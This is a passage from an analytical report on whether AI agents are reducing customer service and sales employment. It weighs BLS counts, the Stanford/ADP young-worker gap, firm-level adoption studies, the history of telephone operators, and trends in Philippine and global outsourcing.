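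The break-even calculation also supports this, since cheaper AI with the same abilities lowers the elasticity needed to keep staff employed. But the simulation's result may not apply to a support centre. Firms in the simulation fill positions from a mixed pool of applicants, so people get a share of any expansion. A firm with an AI agent usually sends it every suitable contact first and leaves staff the rest. The simulation also assumes an elasticity of at least 1.5, which is probably too high for free support. Unemployment rose by 23.7 points in Fofanah's version with a fixed number of positions, which is closer to a support centre with a fixed number of enquiries.

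A simulation can show that an argument is internally consistent and which assumptions it depends on. Fofanah's simulation shows that a fall in dismissals doesn't prove that AI has stopped displacing people. We can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in a real economy, because Fofanah chose the elasticity, fixed the wages and put 300 people in a market with about 250 jobs.

The results of other models depend just as heavily on their assumptions. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks and about 60% if new tasks offset automation. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which the same fall in the price of AI reduces demand for formal workers if AI replaces them and raises it if AI complements them.

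### What happened to the telephone operators

Early telephone exchanges employed operators, nearly all young women, who connected each call by plugging wires into a board. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the US network, moved over half of it to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. The switch in each city took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

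Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 261 smaller cities that switched to dial telephone service by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that didn't. After a switch, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work required more experience, much as escalated customer contacts do now.

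The switch to dialling did not produce growth that could bring the operators' jobs back. Telephone rates usually rose afterwards, because AT&T used the investment to justify higher charges. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, too little to make other firms expand.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow the women who worked as operators from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. Ten years on, operators in cities that switched were about eight percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of their counterparts elsewhere.

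Young women who reached working age after a switch did much better. Their employment rate didn't fall, and more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. The employment estimate isn't precise enough to firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The youngest also moved into somewhat lower-paying work. Still, most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have gone to the telephone company. Where the Great Depression was most severe, employment fell after a switch.

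Demand for operators fell permanently, while demand for young women's work held up. The basic task model doesn't capture the difference between the two groups because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, it assumes that displaced workers move straight into other jobs.

Customer service employs a similar share of workers to telephone operation before dial telephones. AI agents are spreading more gradually than dial telephones, which replaced operators within minutes at each exchange, so people can choose other careers before the jobs go, and contact centres can shrink without dismissing many staff. But dial telephones didn't automate other office work, such as typing and filing, while language models can do much of the office work that a representative might look for today.

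## Has US employment in support and sales fallen, and is AI the cause?

Between May 2024 and May 2025 the United States lost 130,180 customer service representative jobs, a drop of 4.8%, even though total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg report on the government's annual survey of employers. Employment of wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, excluding those who sell technical and scientific products, fell by 28,670, or 2.3%.

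Recent job losses in the occupations that AI seems likely to affect are concentrated in customer service. In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations, with about 10 million workers, that it thought AI could reasonably be expected to affect. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health care industry, employment in these occupations fell by 1.6% in the year to May 2025, or roughly 150,000 jobs. Customer service representatives account for about 130,000 of those, so the other 16 occupations barely shrank overall. If AI were already cutting jobs wherever it can do much of the work, the losses would probably be more widely spread.

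The decline also began before most firms had an AI agent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* puts the number of representatives at 2,858,710. A year later the survey's figure was 2,725,930, as reproduced on the web page *Customer Service Representatives salary*. Employment therefore fell by 4.6%, almost the same as in the following year, although AI agents improved a lot in between. The survey may hide some change of pace, because the Bureau bases each estimate on three years of employers' answers, which smooths out sudden moves.

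### Where the figure of 218,000 comes from

The widely quoted figure of 218,000 jobs lost in a year seems to come from subtracting one official count from another. The Bureau publishes an employer survey and a separate count that it uses as the starting point for its projections, and the table shows both. The projections count for 2024 comes from WageDex's *Career Outlook*, which copies the Bureau's data.

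| Official count of representatives | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey (May) | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −130,180 (−4.8%) |
| Projections count | 2,814,000 | 2,666,000 | −148,000 (−5.3%) |

The 2025 survey figure is 218,250 lower than the 2024 projections figure, but 88,000 of that gap already existed in 2024 because the projections count includes self-employed people and the survey doesn't. Taken separately, each count shows a loss of about 5%. The survey is probably the better guide to the change because the Bureau rebuilds its projections count every year.

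### Young people are missing out on jobs

The payroll company ADP handles pay for about one in six US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

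Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, using the same simple measure for both dates. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, gave a gap of 13%, but that figure is not comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole.

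Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% over the period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. A 19% gap among young workers hardly affects the total because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Multiplying those shares by the 21-point difference in growth gives a shortfall of about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample.

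The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them any faster than before. This fits the way most customer service employers have cut staff, by leaving vacancies unfilled. When a firm stops hiring, its number of young workers falls first, even if it isn't targeting them, because so many of them are new recruits. Base pay for young workers in exposed jobs has changed about as much as it has elsewhere.

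Customer service follows the same pattern. According to the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries Dashboard*, employment of representatives has fallen noticeably since 2022 among those aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and grown in every older group. The growth among older staff is hard to reconcile with the official survey, which shows the whole occupation shrinking by 9.2% in two years.

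The sample probably explains much of the difference. It includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and firms that survive tend to grow. Employment at these firms rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% nationally. The sample excludes contact centres that closed or switched to another payroll company, and some of the missing support jobs may have been there.

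### How far to trust the Stanford gap

On whether AI is causing the change, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively" (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026). They give three main reasons for caution.

Controlling for education weakens the result most. Jobs with high AI exposure also tend to require a degree, and young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to nine points. In a second sample, which starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment cut it from 19 points to six, and the remaining gap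 could be due to chance.

Controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach. The problem is smaller for customer service, where employers usually ask only for a high school diploma. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, with a visible difference among workers up to age 30. Employment of customer service representatives also declined up to that age.

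The second difficulty is that the trends began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment grew much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, and the gap reached 13 points by mid-2020. The most exposed jobs have since lost 30 points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, returning the two groups to roughly their 2018 and 2019 positions by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The Canaries Dashboard reports that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain the earlier changes.

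The last reason is that the size of the gap depends on the sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about two points between 2022 and 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for a similar period. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Contact centres serve all of these industries, so it isn't obvious which figure suits them better.

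The ADP records also don't show which firms use AI, because ADP removes the firms' names. The researchers compared states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least in the states where they use it least. But states with high and low Claude use probably also differ in their industries.

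They also used Anthropic's data on whether people use AI to automate or augment work in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common but didn't fall in the same way where augmentation was common. This is their most direct evidence that AI plays a part, since interest rates have no obvious reason to affect jobs differently depending on how people use Claude. But Anthropic's categories can count AI assistance as automation, so the evidence is less clear for customer service than for most jobs.

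### What happened at firms that bought AI

Three studies look at individual firms instead of occupations. The first, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), matches payments made through Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, with staffing records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. It counts a firm as an AI adopter once the firm has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Of the 21,559 firms, 5,633 had done so. The study compares each adopter with firms that adopted later, because firms that never adopted were already growing more slowly.

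The result depended on how much firms spent on AI. The top third of adopters by spending per employee, which averaged $34 a month, employed about 10.2% more people over the next two years than if they had grown at the same rate as later adopters. Their sales staff grew by 10.3%, their customer service staff by 6.3% and their entry-level staff by 12%. The other adopters spent about $3 per employee and saw no clear change. Their customer service staff shrank by 2%, which could be chance.

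The heavy spenders were small firms, with 27 employees on average, compared with 193 at the lighter spenders. Multiplying these averages by the number of firms gives about 44,000 employees at the heavy spenders and 768,000 at the lighter spenders. A 10.2% rise in the first group adds about 4,500 jobs, while the estimated 0.6% fall in the second removes about 4,600. The estimate for the second group is too imprecise to rely on, but even a small fall there could cancel out a 10% rise at the heavy spenders. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

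A bigger problem for our question is that Kharazian and colleagues don't mention AI agents for customer support among their categories of AI, which include language models, coding tools, computing power, image generators and research software. A firm that replaced half its representatives with such agents and bought no other AI could appear in the data as a firm without AI. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio Labs. Their closing advice that young people choose employers that use AI goes further than the data allow.

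*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payments from the same platform to study spending on freelancers. By autumn 2025, firms that had spent a lot on online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release had adopted AI earlier and more heavily than other firms and had cut their spending on freelancers. Among the quarter of firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with about three cents more spent on AI model providers.

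This is direct evidence of substitution, and Stevens takes it as a sign of very large savings. But the ratio doesn't mean that AI does a dollar's worth of freelance work for three cents, because a firm may have dropped some of the work, given some to its employees, or bought AI inside other software that Stevens's measure leaves out. The marketplaces also cover many other kinds of work, including design and programming. The official employer survey would miss this substitution because it doesn't count self-employed people.

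### Fewer job advertisements

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three studies about AI agents in particular, though it covers agents of every kind. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of AI models. It measures agent use by how much text the models processed each week in replies that ended with a request to use a tool, such as searching a database or running code. By this measure, agent use grew from under 1% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 77% in September 2026.

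Borri and colleagues then calculated how closely the share prices of 1,784 listed companies moved with the weekly growth in agent use. A company had high exposure if its shares did better in weeks when agent use grew fast. They treat exposure as a measure of how much investors think AI agents matter to the company. As a check, they found that companies with high exposure later mentioned AI agents more often in their filings.

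Job advertisements then grew more slowly at companies with higher exposure. One standard deviation more exposure, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth, went with 2.1% slower growth over six months and 3.2% over nine. To check that a company's own troubles weren't affecting both its share price and its hiring, Borri and colleagues also looked at Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, holding each company's exposure at its level just before the release. In the months before the release, advertisements did not differ significantly by exposure. In the six months after it, one standard deviation more exposure went with 4.7% fewer advertisements.

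The drop was in junior and mid-level jobs. The researchers found no clear effect on senior jobs or on those asking for at least six years of experience. They found little effect on advertisements that asked applicants to use AI tools, and a drop of about 5% in the others.

Whether this extends to support and sales is uncertain. Claude Code is mainly a programming tool, and a third of the text in a sample of OpenRouter's recent traffic was for programming. Share prices are also an indirect measure of how companies use AI. And a fall in job advertisements can mean a much smaller percentage fall in employment. If a company with 1,000 staff normally hires 100 people every six months, hiring 4.7% fewer would leave it with about five fewer people than otherwise after six months, or 0.5% of its workforce. A drop of that size would be hard to see in employment figures for several years.

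### How firms can grow while the occupation shrinks

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The firms that spend most on AI are mostly small and growing, so they can add representatives while the occupation shrinks elsewhere, and they may even cause some of that shrinkage. Suppose two rival shops each employ 100 representatives. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other, and grows to 110, while the other shrinks to 80. Total employment has fallen by 10, but comparing the two shops would make it look as though AI had greatly increased employment. Kharazian and colleagues compare early adopters with later ones, which may well be their competitors, so some of the 10.2% rise could reflect this kind of shift between firms.

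The studies also measure different things. The Stanford economists follow employees of larger firms, Stevens follows payments to freelancers, and Borri and colleagues count vacancies at listed companies. A company could cut its freelancers and advertise fewer jobs while keeping every employee, so the studies' results could differ without contradicting one another.

Other studies don't settle the disagreement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises several of them. One found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, the opposite of what Kharazian and colleagues found. Another found the same divide between younger and older workers in Denmark, but no link between that divide and whether employers encouraged AI use. Researchers at Yale found little relation between AI exposure and total employment.

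Anthropic's 2026 labour market study, which ranked customer service representatives second for observed exposure to AI, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed jobs since late 2022. It did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those jobs. Unemployment is a poor measure of this kind of change. If a 22-year-old who would once have joined a contact centre works in a warehouse instead, the contact centre has lost a job but unemployment hasn't risen.

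### Could something else explain the fall?

At least four other causes could have reduced support jobs since 2022, and the data rule out none of them completely for this occupation.

The end of the post-pandemic hiring surge probably explains some of the early job losses and less of the later ones. Firms hired heavily as the economy recovered and may have been returning to normal staffing levels, but in that case the decline would probably have slowed once they reached them. Instead, the number of representatives fell by 4.6% and then by 4.8%. The Stanford gap also kept widening long after exposed jobs had lost their pandemic gains, and it persisted when the economists left out technology firms, which had done much of the hiring.

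Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Their 18-point gap did not change when they allowed for interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and reflects goods industries more than services, so it might miss an effect on jobs in a mortgage lender's call center, for example. But rates have since fallen and the gap hasn't closed.

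Offshoring is much harder to dismiss, because an American support job that moves to Manila disappears from the official count just as one taken over by an AI agent does. Among jobs that people can't do from home, which are also hard to send abroad, the Stanford economists still found slower growth for young workers with high AI exposure, so offshoring can't explain the whole gap across the economy. But this result is weak evidence about customer service, which is among the easiest work to do remotely. Remote work raises a similar problem. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the drop in junior hiring, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for it reduces their gap only from 18 points to 15.

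Firms could also have kept adding older self-service tools that need no language model, such as websites and phone menus. Gartner found that customers use company chatbots no more than they did in 2022, which suggests that savings from self-service weren't growing quickly, at least for chatbots. Some of the fall in employment may instead come from customers taking their problems to outside AI such as ChatGPT.

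### How much could AI agents have done by May 2025?

Sales of AI agents also seem too small to explain the loss. Fin, one of the best-selling agents, had annual revenue of roughly $22 million in May 2025, estimated from the growth rate reported a year later. At $0.99 each, that pays for 22 million resolved conversations a year. If each would have taken $5 of staff time, Fin replaced about $110 million of work a year, or around 2,500 representatives at the median wage, some of them outside the United States. AI agents would have needed to replace more than fifty times as much work as Fin did to account for the 130,180 jobs. Fin had many competitors, and large companies build their own systems, but the gap is still very large.

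AI assistance might explain more of the decline, or almost none of it. If a third of representatives gained an assistant during that year and the number of contacts stayed the same, a 14% increase in their output, as at the software company, would have reduced the staff firms needed by about 4%, which is most of the decline. A 1% reduction in chat time, as at Alibaba, would have reduced it by about 0.3%.

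Some firms also cut staff because they expected AI to take over the work, as Commonwealth Bank did in 2025. Those cuts are an effect of AI even though it wasn't yet doing the job. But in Gartner's surveys, only about a fifth of organisations had cut representatives because of AI, so most of the decline up to May 2025 probably had other causes, most likely offshoring and cautious hiring. AI's share has almost certainly grown since, because firms have bought many more AI agents and the agents are much better. The official survey for May 2026, which would show whether the decline has sped up, isn't out yet.

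### From a 5% fall to nearly half

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall 5.3%, from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, while total employment grows 3.5%. Forrester expects customer service jobs to fall by nearly half by 2030. The table applies these and other forecasts to the Bureau's 2025 count.

| Forecast or trend | Fall per year | Jobs left in 2030 |
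|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.5% | 2.59 million |
| Cuts that leaders attribute to AI in Gartner's 2026 survey | 2.3% | 2.37 million |
| Official survey trend since 2023 | 4.7% | 2.10 million |
| Ashish Nagar of Level AI, most pessimistic case | 6.9% | 1.87 million |
| Forrester | about 12% | about 1.4 million |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service representatives to lose about 0.5% of their jobs a year, although they have been losing nearly 5%. The Bureau previously projected in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) that the occupation would lose 153,700 jobs over ten years because AI would make office and support staff more efficient. By the Bureau's count, the occupation lost 148,000 jobs in the first year. The Bureau then projected almost the same percentage fall again, starting from the lower employment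 level.

The Bureau generally doesn't just extend recent trends. For example, it expects employment of sales engineers to grow by 5.5% between 2024 and 2034, although that employment fell by 13.2% between 2022 and 2025. This sensibly avoids treating a bad year as permanent, but it makes the projections slow to reflect a permanent change.

The Bureau is even more optimistic about sales jobs. It expects the number of retail salespeople, the largest sales occupation, to fall by only 0.3% over the decade. Wholesale sales representatives lost 28,670 jobs in one year, but they aren't among the 30 occupations with the largest projected losses. The smallest loss on that list is about 13,200 jobs, so the Bureau expects them to lose fewer than that over ten years. Telemarketers aren't on the list either, but so few remain that even a steep percentage fall wouldn't put them on it. Debt collectors, whose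 work AI has been doing since before language models, are on the list, with a projected fall of 10.4%.

Forrester's forecast has the opposite problem. At the Bureau's turnover rate of 11% a year, the occupation could shrink by 12% a year only if employers nationwide immediately stopped replacing leavers and also dismissed some staff. Employers, including the small firms that have only just begun to try AI agents, would have to keep doing this for five years.

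For Forrester's forecast to be right, AI agents would have to resolve about 56% of the contacts that staff handle today, assuming the number of contacts stays the same and escalated contacts take 20% more work, as in the earlier examples. If contacts grew by 5% a year, AI agents would have to resolve about 66%. For the Bureau's projection to be right, they would have to resolve only about 21% by 2035 with no growth in contacts, or 35% if contacts grow by 2% a year.

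Good AI agents already resolve more than half of customer contacts at some firms, so Forrester's forecast could come true without a technical breakthrough. But nearly every employer would have to match the best firms and turn all of the time saved into fewer staff. Firms tend to lag well behind what the technology allows. Adoption has gone furthest in computing, but Kharazian and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's study, people made meaningful use of Claude for only 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, when a language model could in theory help with 94%.

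The Bureau's figure looks too high and Forrester's too low. If the decline continues at its recent rate, the United States will have about 2.1 million representatives in 2030, a fifth fewer than in 2025. The decline could be faster if AI agents add to whatever has been reducing these jobs since 2023, or slower if the earlier losses were mostly a reaction to the hiring of 2021 and 2022. A decline of a fifth would still leave openings for new recruits, but fewer of them. The Bureau has already cut its estimate of yearly openings from 341,700 in its previous projection to 289,500 in the current one.

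## What has happened to outsourced and offshore workers?

Some US support jobs have moved to outsourcing providers in other countries. AI agents can replace the providers' staff too, and a contract like Commonwealth Bank's with Nutun is easier for a client to cut than its own staff, because the client pays no redundancy money, faces no union and keeps the same headcount.

Job losses can be hard to see even in the workers' own country. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* describes "floating status", which legally allows Philippine employers to suspend people for up to six months without formally ending their employment. The American provider TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people. Dozens of former employees complained to the Department of Labor that they had lost their jobs because the phone company Verizon had ended its contract. Verizon may have switched to AI or just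 to another provider.

Replacing offshore staff is easy, but it saves less than replacing American staff. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) gives the Philippine contact centre association's 2025 figures of $33.9 billion in revenue and 1.68 million staff. Clients paid about $20,200 a year per worker, less than half the median pay of an American representative. At 280 six-minute calls a week for 46 weeks, that is about $1.57 a call, close to the $1.50 in the earlier examples and below Zendesk's $2 pay-as-you-go price for an AI resolution. Gartner predicts that by 2030 an AI resolution will cost more than $3 and many offshore staff will be cheaper, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026).

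A firm would therefore save the most by replacing its domestic staff with AI first, though cutting outsourced work first would cause the least trouble.

### Did AI create jobs in the Philippines?

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is increasing offshore work. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his finding that call centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. Slok calls this "Jevons paradox in action", which would mean that lower costs have raised demand enough to create more jobs than AI has replaced.

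But the 2 million is almost certainly a rounded total for the whole outsourcing industry. Slok's source is the industry's trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, which puts employment in 2025 at about 1.9 million. That total also covers software, engineering and game development, according to a classification by the BSP Research Academy at the Philippine central bank. The contact centre association's figure of 1.68 million is closer to what Slok describes, but it also includes people who do accounting, personnel administration and content moderation for clients.

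The growth is also smaller than "nearly doubling" suggests. *AI Agents Aren’t Replacing Human Agents in Customer Service Yet*, a blog post from AmplifAI, which sells software to contact centres, puts the industry at 1.15 million people in 2016 and 1.9 million in 2025, a rise of 65%, or 5.7% a year. Growth was 8.2% in 2023, according to Nearshore Americas, and 3.7% in 2025. Hiring slowed as more clients adopted AI, when it should have sped up if AI were creating these jobs by making service cheaper. Other causes may have hidden some of AI's effect, though.

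Relocation could explain much of the remaining growth. Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, while the United States lost 130,180 customer service jobs in the year to May. When an American company moves a job to Manila, Philippine employment rises even though the company buys no more service than before. Even if all the new Philippine jobs had come from the United States, they would account for less than half of the American loss, and some must have served customers in other countries. AI may be making relocation easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software handles language better.

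*Where is the AI jobs shock* (Slok, 2026) relies on national unemployment rates, which have fallen since 2021 to about 5% in the Philippines and 6% in India. These rates would barely change if one industry collapsed. If Philippine contact centres dismissed a tenth of their staff, or 168,000 people, and none found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, because the labour force is roughly 50 million.

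### A worldwide count that is falling

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that call centre headcount worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no earlier quarter in records going back to 2009. The most recent drop was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT. Since then they have stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general economic slump there is an unlikely cause.

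Revelio relies on online professional profiles, so it has to allow for workers who have no profile or who change jobs without updating theirs. Both are probably common among call centre staff in poorer countries, and late updates make estimates for the most recent quarters the least certain.

Revelio's data only roughly match the official figures for the US economy as a whole. In a comparison by EPI (2026), a US think tank, the official figures showed an average gain of 209,000 jobs a month in the last three months of 2024, while Revelio's showed 101,000. Both slowed sharply during 2025, but in the final three months Revelio's data still showed a gain of 31,000 a month and the official figures showed a loss of 22,000. A fall that lasts eight quarters is probably real, but the 5.3% figure could easily be off by a few percentage points.

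The analyst firm Cavell, by contrast, projects that demand for human contact centre staff will grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, according to Human Resources Director. Cavell also calculates that automation will prevent about 1.9 million more jobs from being created, which is more than half of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. These figures are forecasts, whereas Revelio's count covers what has already happened.

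Contact centre employment can rise in the Philippines while it falls worldwide, because the country has at most 11% of the world's contact centre staff by Cavell's count. If Philippine headcount grows by 4% a year while the world's falls by about 2%, headcount elsewhere must be falling by about 3% a year, which is slower than the recent decline in the United States.

Philippine growth is harder to reconcile with Revelio's finding that call centre jobs in middle-income countries have stalled or fallen. The Philippines may be an exception, or its growth may be in other work. If 30% of the workers counted by the contact centre association did back-office work such as accounting in 2024, growth of about 12% in those jobs would account for all 60,000 jobs added in 2025. That rate is plausible, since TP, one of the largest outsourcing providers, reports double-digit growth in back-office revenue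 in the Americas.

Revelio's count is therefore better evidence about call centres than the Philippine total, although it can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

### What the industry expects by 2028

In July 2026 the Philippine industry body cut its targets for 2028. The last column of the table shows revenue per worker.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
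| 2026 forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,600 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new high estimate | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low estimate | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The low estimate would leave the industry with fewer people than it had in 2025. Nearshore Americas calls this growth without jobs, and the headline of *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026), in Manila's Chinese-language newspaper 菲律宾商报, credits AI with raising output without adding people. But the industry's 2022 plan already assumed revenue of $23,600 per worker in 2028, and the new estimates assume almost exactly the same, with lower total revenue.

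That is what we would expect if clients were buying AI agents directly from companies like Intercom, because the provider would lose revenue as well as jobs. If providers were instead using AI to do the same work with fewer people, revenue per worker should rise faster than planned, unless clients demanded the savings as lower prices.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. Jack Madrid, then head of the industry body, blamed AI, changes in what clients buy, and competition from other countries. The economist JC Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the original target was too ambitious, because reaching it from 2025 would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. Reaching the new high estimate would require about 4%, close to the 2025 rate. Punongbayan adds that American proposals to discourage offshoring may lead clients to postpone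 expansion even before any law passes.

The contact centre association expects 1.73 million staff by the end of 2026, a rise of 2.8%. Its president said that the growth in 2025 "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement", but AI could still have removed jobs if the industry would have grown faster without it. *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that by September Madrid was describing a strategy that had moved from adding headcount to building skills.

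Outsourcing employs nearly 6 million people in India and generates about 7% of the country's GDP, according to a report by the broadcaster CNA that Hiru News in Sri Lanka appears to have republished. These figures are less informative about customer service because India leads the world in IT outsourcing and many of these workers are software engineers. TP reported strong results in India in the first half of 2026 because clients kept moving work offshore.

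### What the providers report

TP's *2026 first half results* (2026) show revenue of €4,883 million, down 1.7% after adjusting for exchange rates and acquisitions. TP, formerly Teleperformance, is based in Paris and works in close to 100 countries. Its customer care revenue grew by a low single-digit percentage. The overall fall came mainly from "Trust & Safety", which checks content for online platforms, and where TP says automation has reduced the work and competition has increased. Revenue from the rest of the company grew by 1.7%. If Trust & Safety made up a tenth of revenue a year earlier, it shrank by about a third.

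TP's revenue is a poor guide to how many people it employs. TP attributes the fall in its revenue partly to clients moving work offshore, which reduces what they pay for the same number of staff. Wage rises in customer care can have the opposite effect, so revenue may grow slightly while the number of staff shrinks.

TP's staff costs came to 71% of revenue, up from 69% a year earlier. TP also booked €109 million of restructuring costs in the half-year, but even if all of that was severance pay within staff costs, the remaining staff costs would still be about 69% of revenue. AI doesn't yet seem to be letting TP earn the same revenue with a much smaller wage bill, although any savings may have gone to clients as lower prices.

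Revelio cites TP's plan to save €150 million to €170 million a year as an example of providers pursuing efficiency through AI. In its results, TP describes the latest expansion of the plan as cuts to administration and overheads, which suggests that many of the savings will come from managers and office staff. The planned savings are also only about 2% of TP's yearly staff costs.

In July TP still expected its 2026 revenue to grow by up to 2%, but in November it forecast a decline and blamed a less favourable market, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). BFM Bourse's *TP sous pression* reports that TP's shares fell by 3.2% when its American rival Concentrix lowered its own outlook at the end of September. Yet Concentrix has also announced a site in Quezon City that it expects to create 4,000 jobs. A provider can expand in the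 Philippines while its business weakens elsewhere, so announcements of new offices are weak evidence about total employment.

TaskUs, a smaller American provider, has gone further than TP in predicting savings from AI agents. In a May 2025 press release promoting one of the company's services, chief executive Bryce Maddock said he expected AI agents made by two other companies, Decagon and Regal, to lower support costs by 25% to 50%.

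If the prediction is right, staff work would fall by more than costs, because part of the saving on staff pays for software. Suppose an offshore contact costs $1.50, the AI agent costs $0.30 for every contact, and contacts escalated to staff take 20% more work than average. Cutting costs by 25% would require the AI agent to resolve 54% of contacts, which would reduce staff work by 45%. Halving costs would require it to resolve 75%, which would reduce staff work by 70%.

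TaskUs doesn't appear to have made such cuts yet. Its revenue was $306.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026), and TaskUs' *Agentic AI & Deployment Services* lists more than 60,000 staff. That is about $20,400 a year in revenue per person, almost the same as in Philippine contact centres, so TaskUs probably still earns most of its money by supplying people.

### Where the workers go

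Few people who leave call centres in middle-income countries move up to better office jobs. Revelio finds that of those who moved to another kind of work, 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product) or software and data jobs. Median pay in those moves rose by 7% to 13%. Half of everyone who moved to another kind of work went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

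These figures cover everyone who moved, including people who left by choice, so workers who lost their jobs may have done worse. Online profiles also tend to miss people who became unemployed or took informal work, such as driving or selling from a stall. Profiles rarely list pay, so the pay changes are presumably estimates based on job titles. All three problems probably make the published figures look better than the real outcomes for displaced workers.

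The better jobs are growing, but they need skills that call centre work doesn't teach. Executives surveyed by the contact centre association ranked AI and automation skills as the most in demand in 2025, and a lack of prepared staff as the main obstacle to using more AI. Punongbayan argues that training should prepare people for jobs that employers are trying to fill, and that governments should judge it by whether trainees get work, keep it and earn more.

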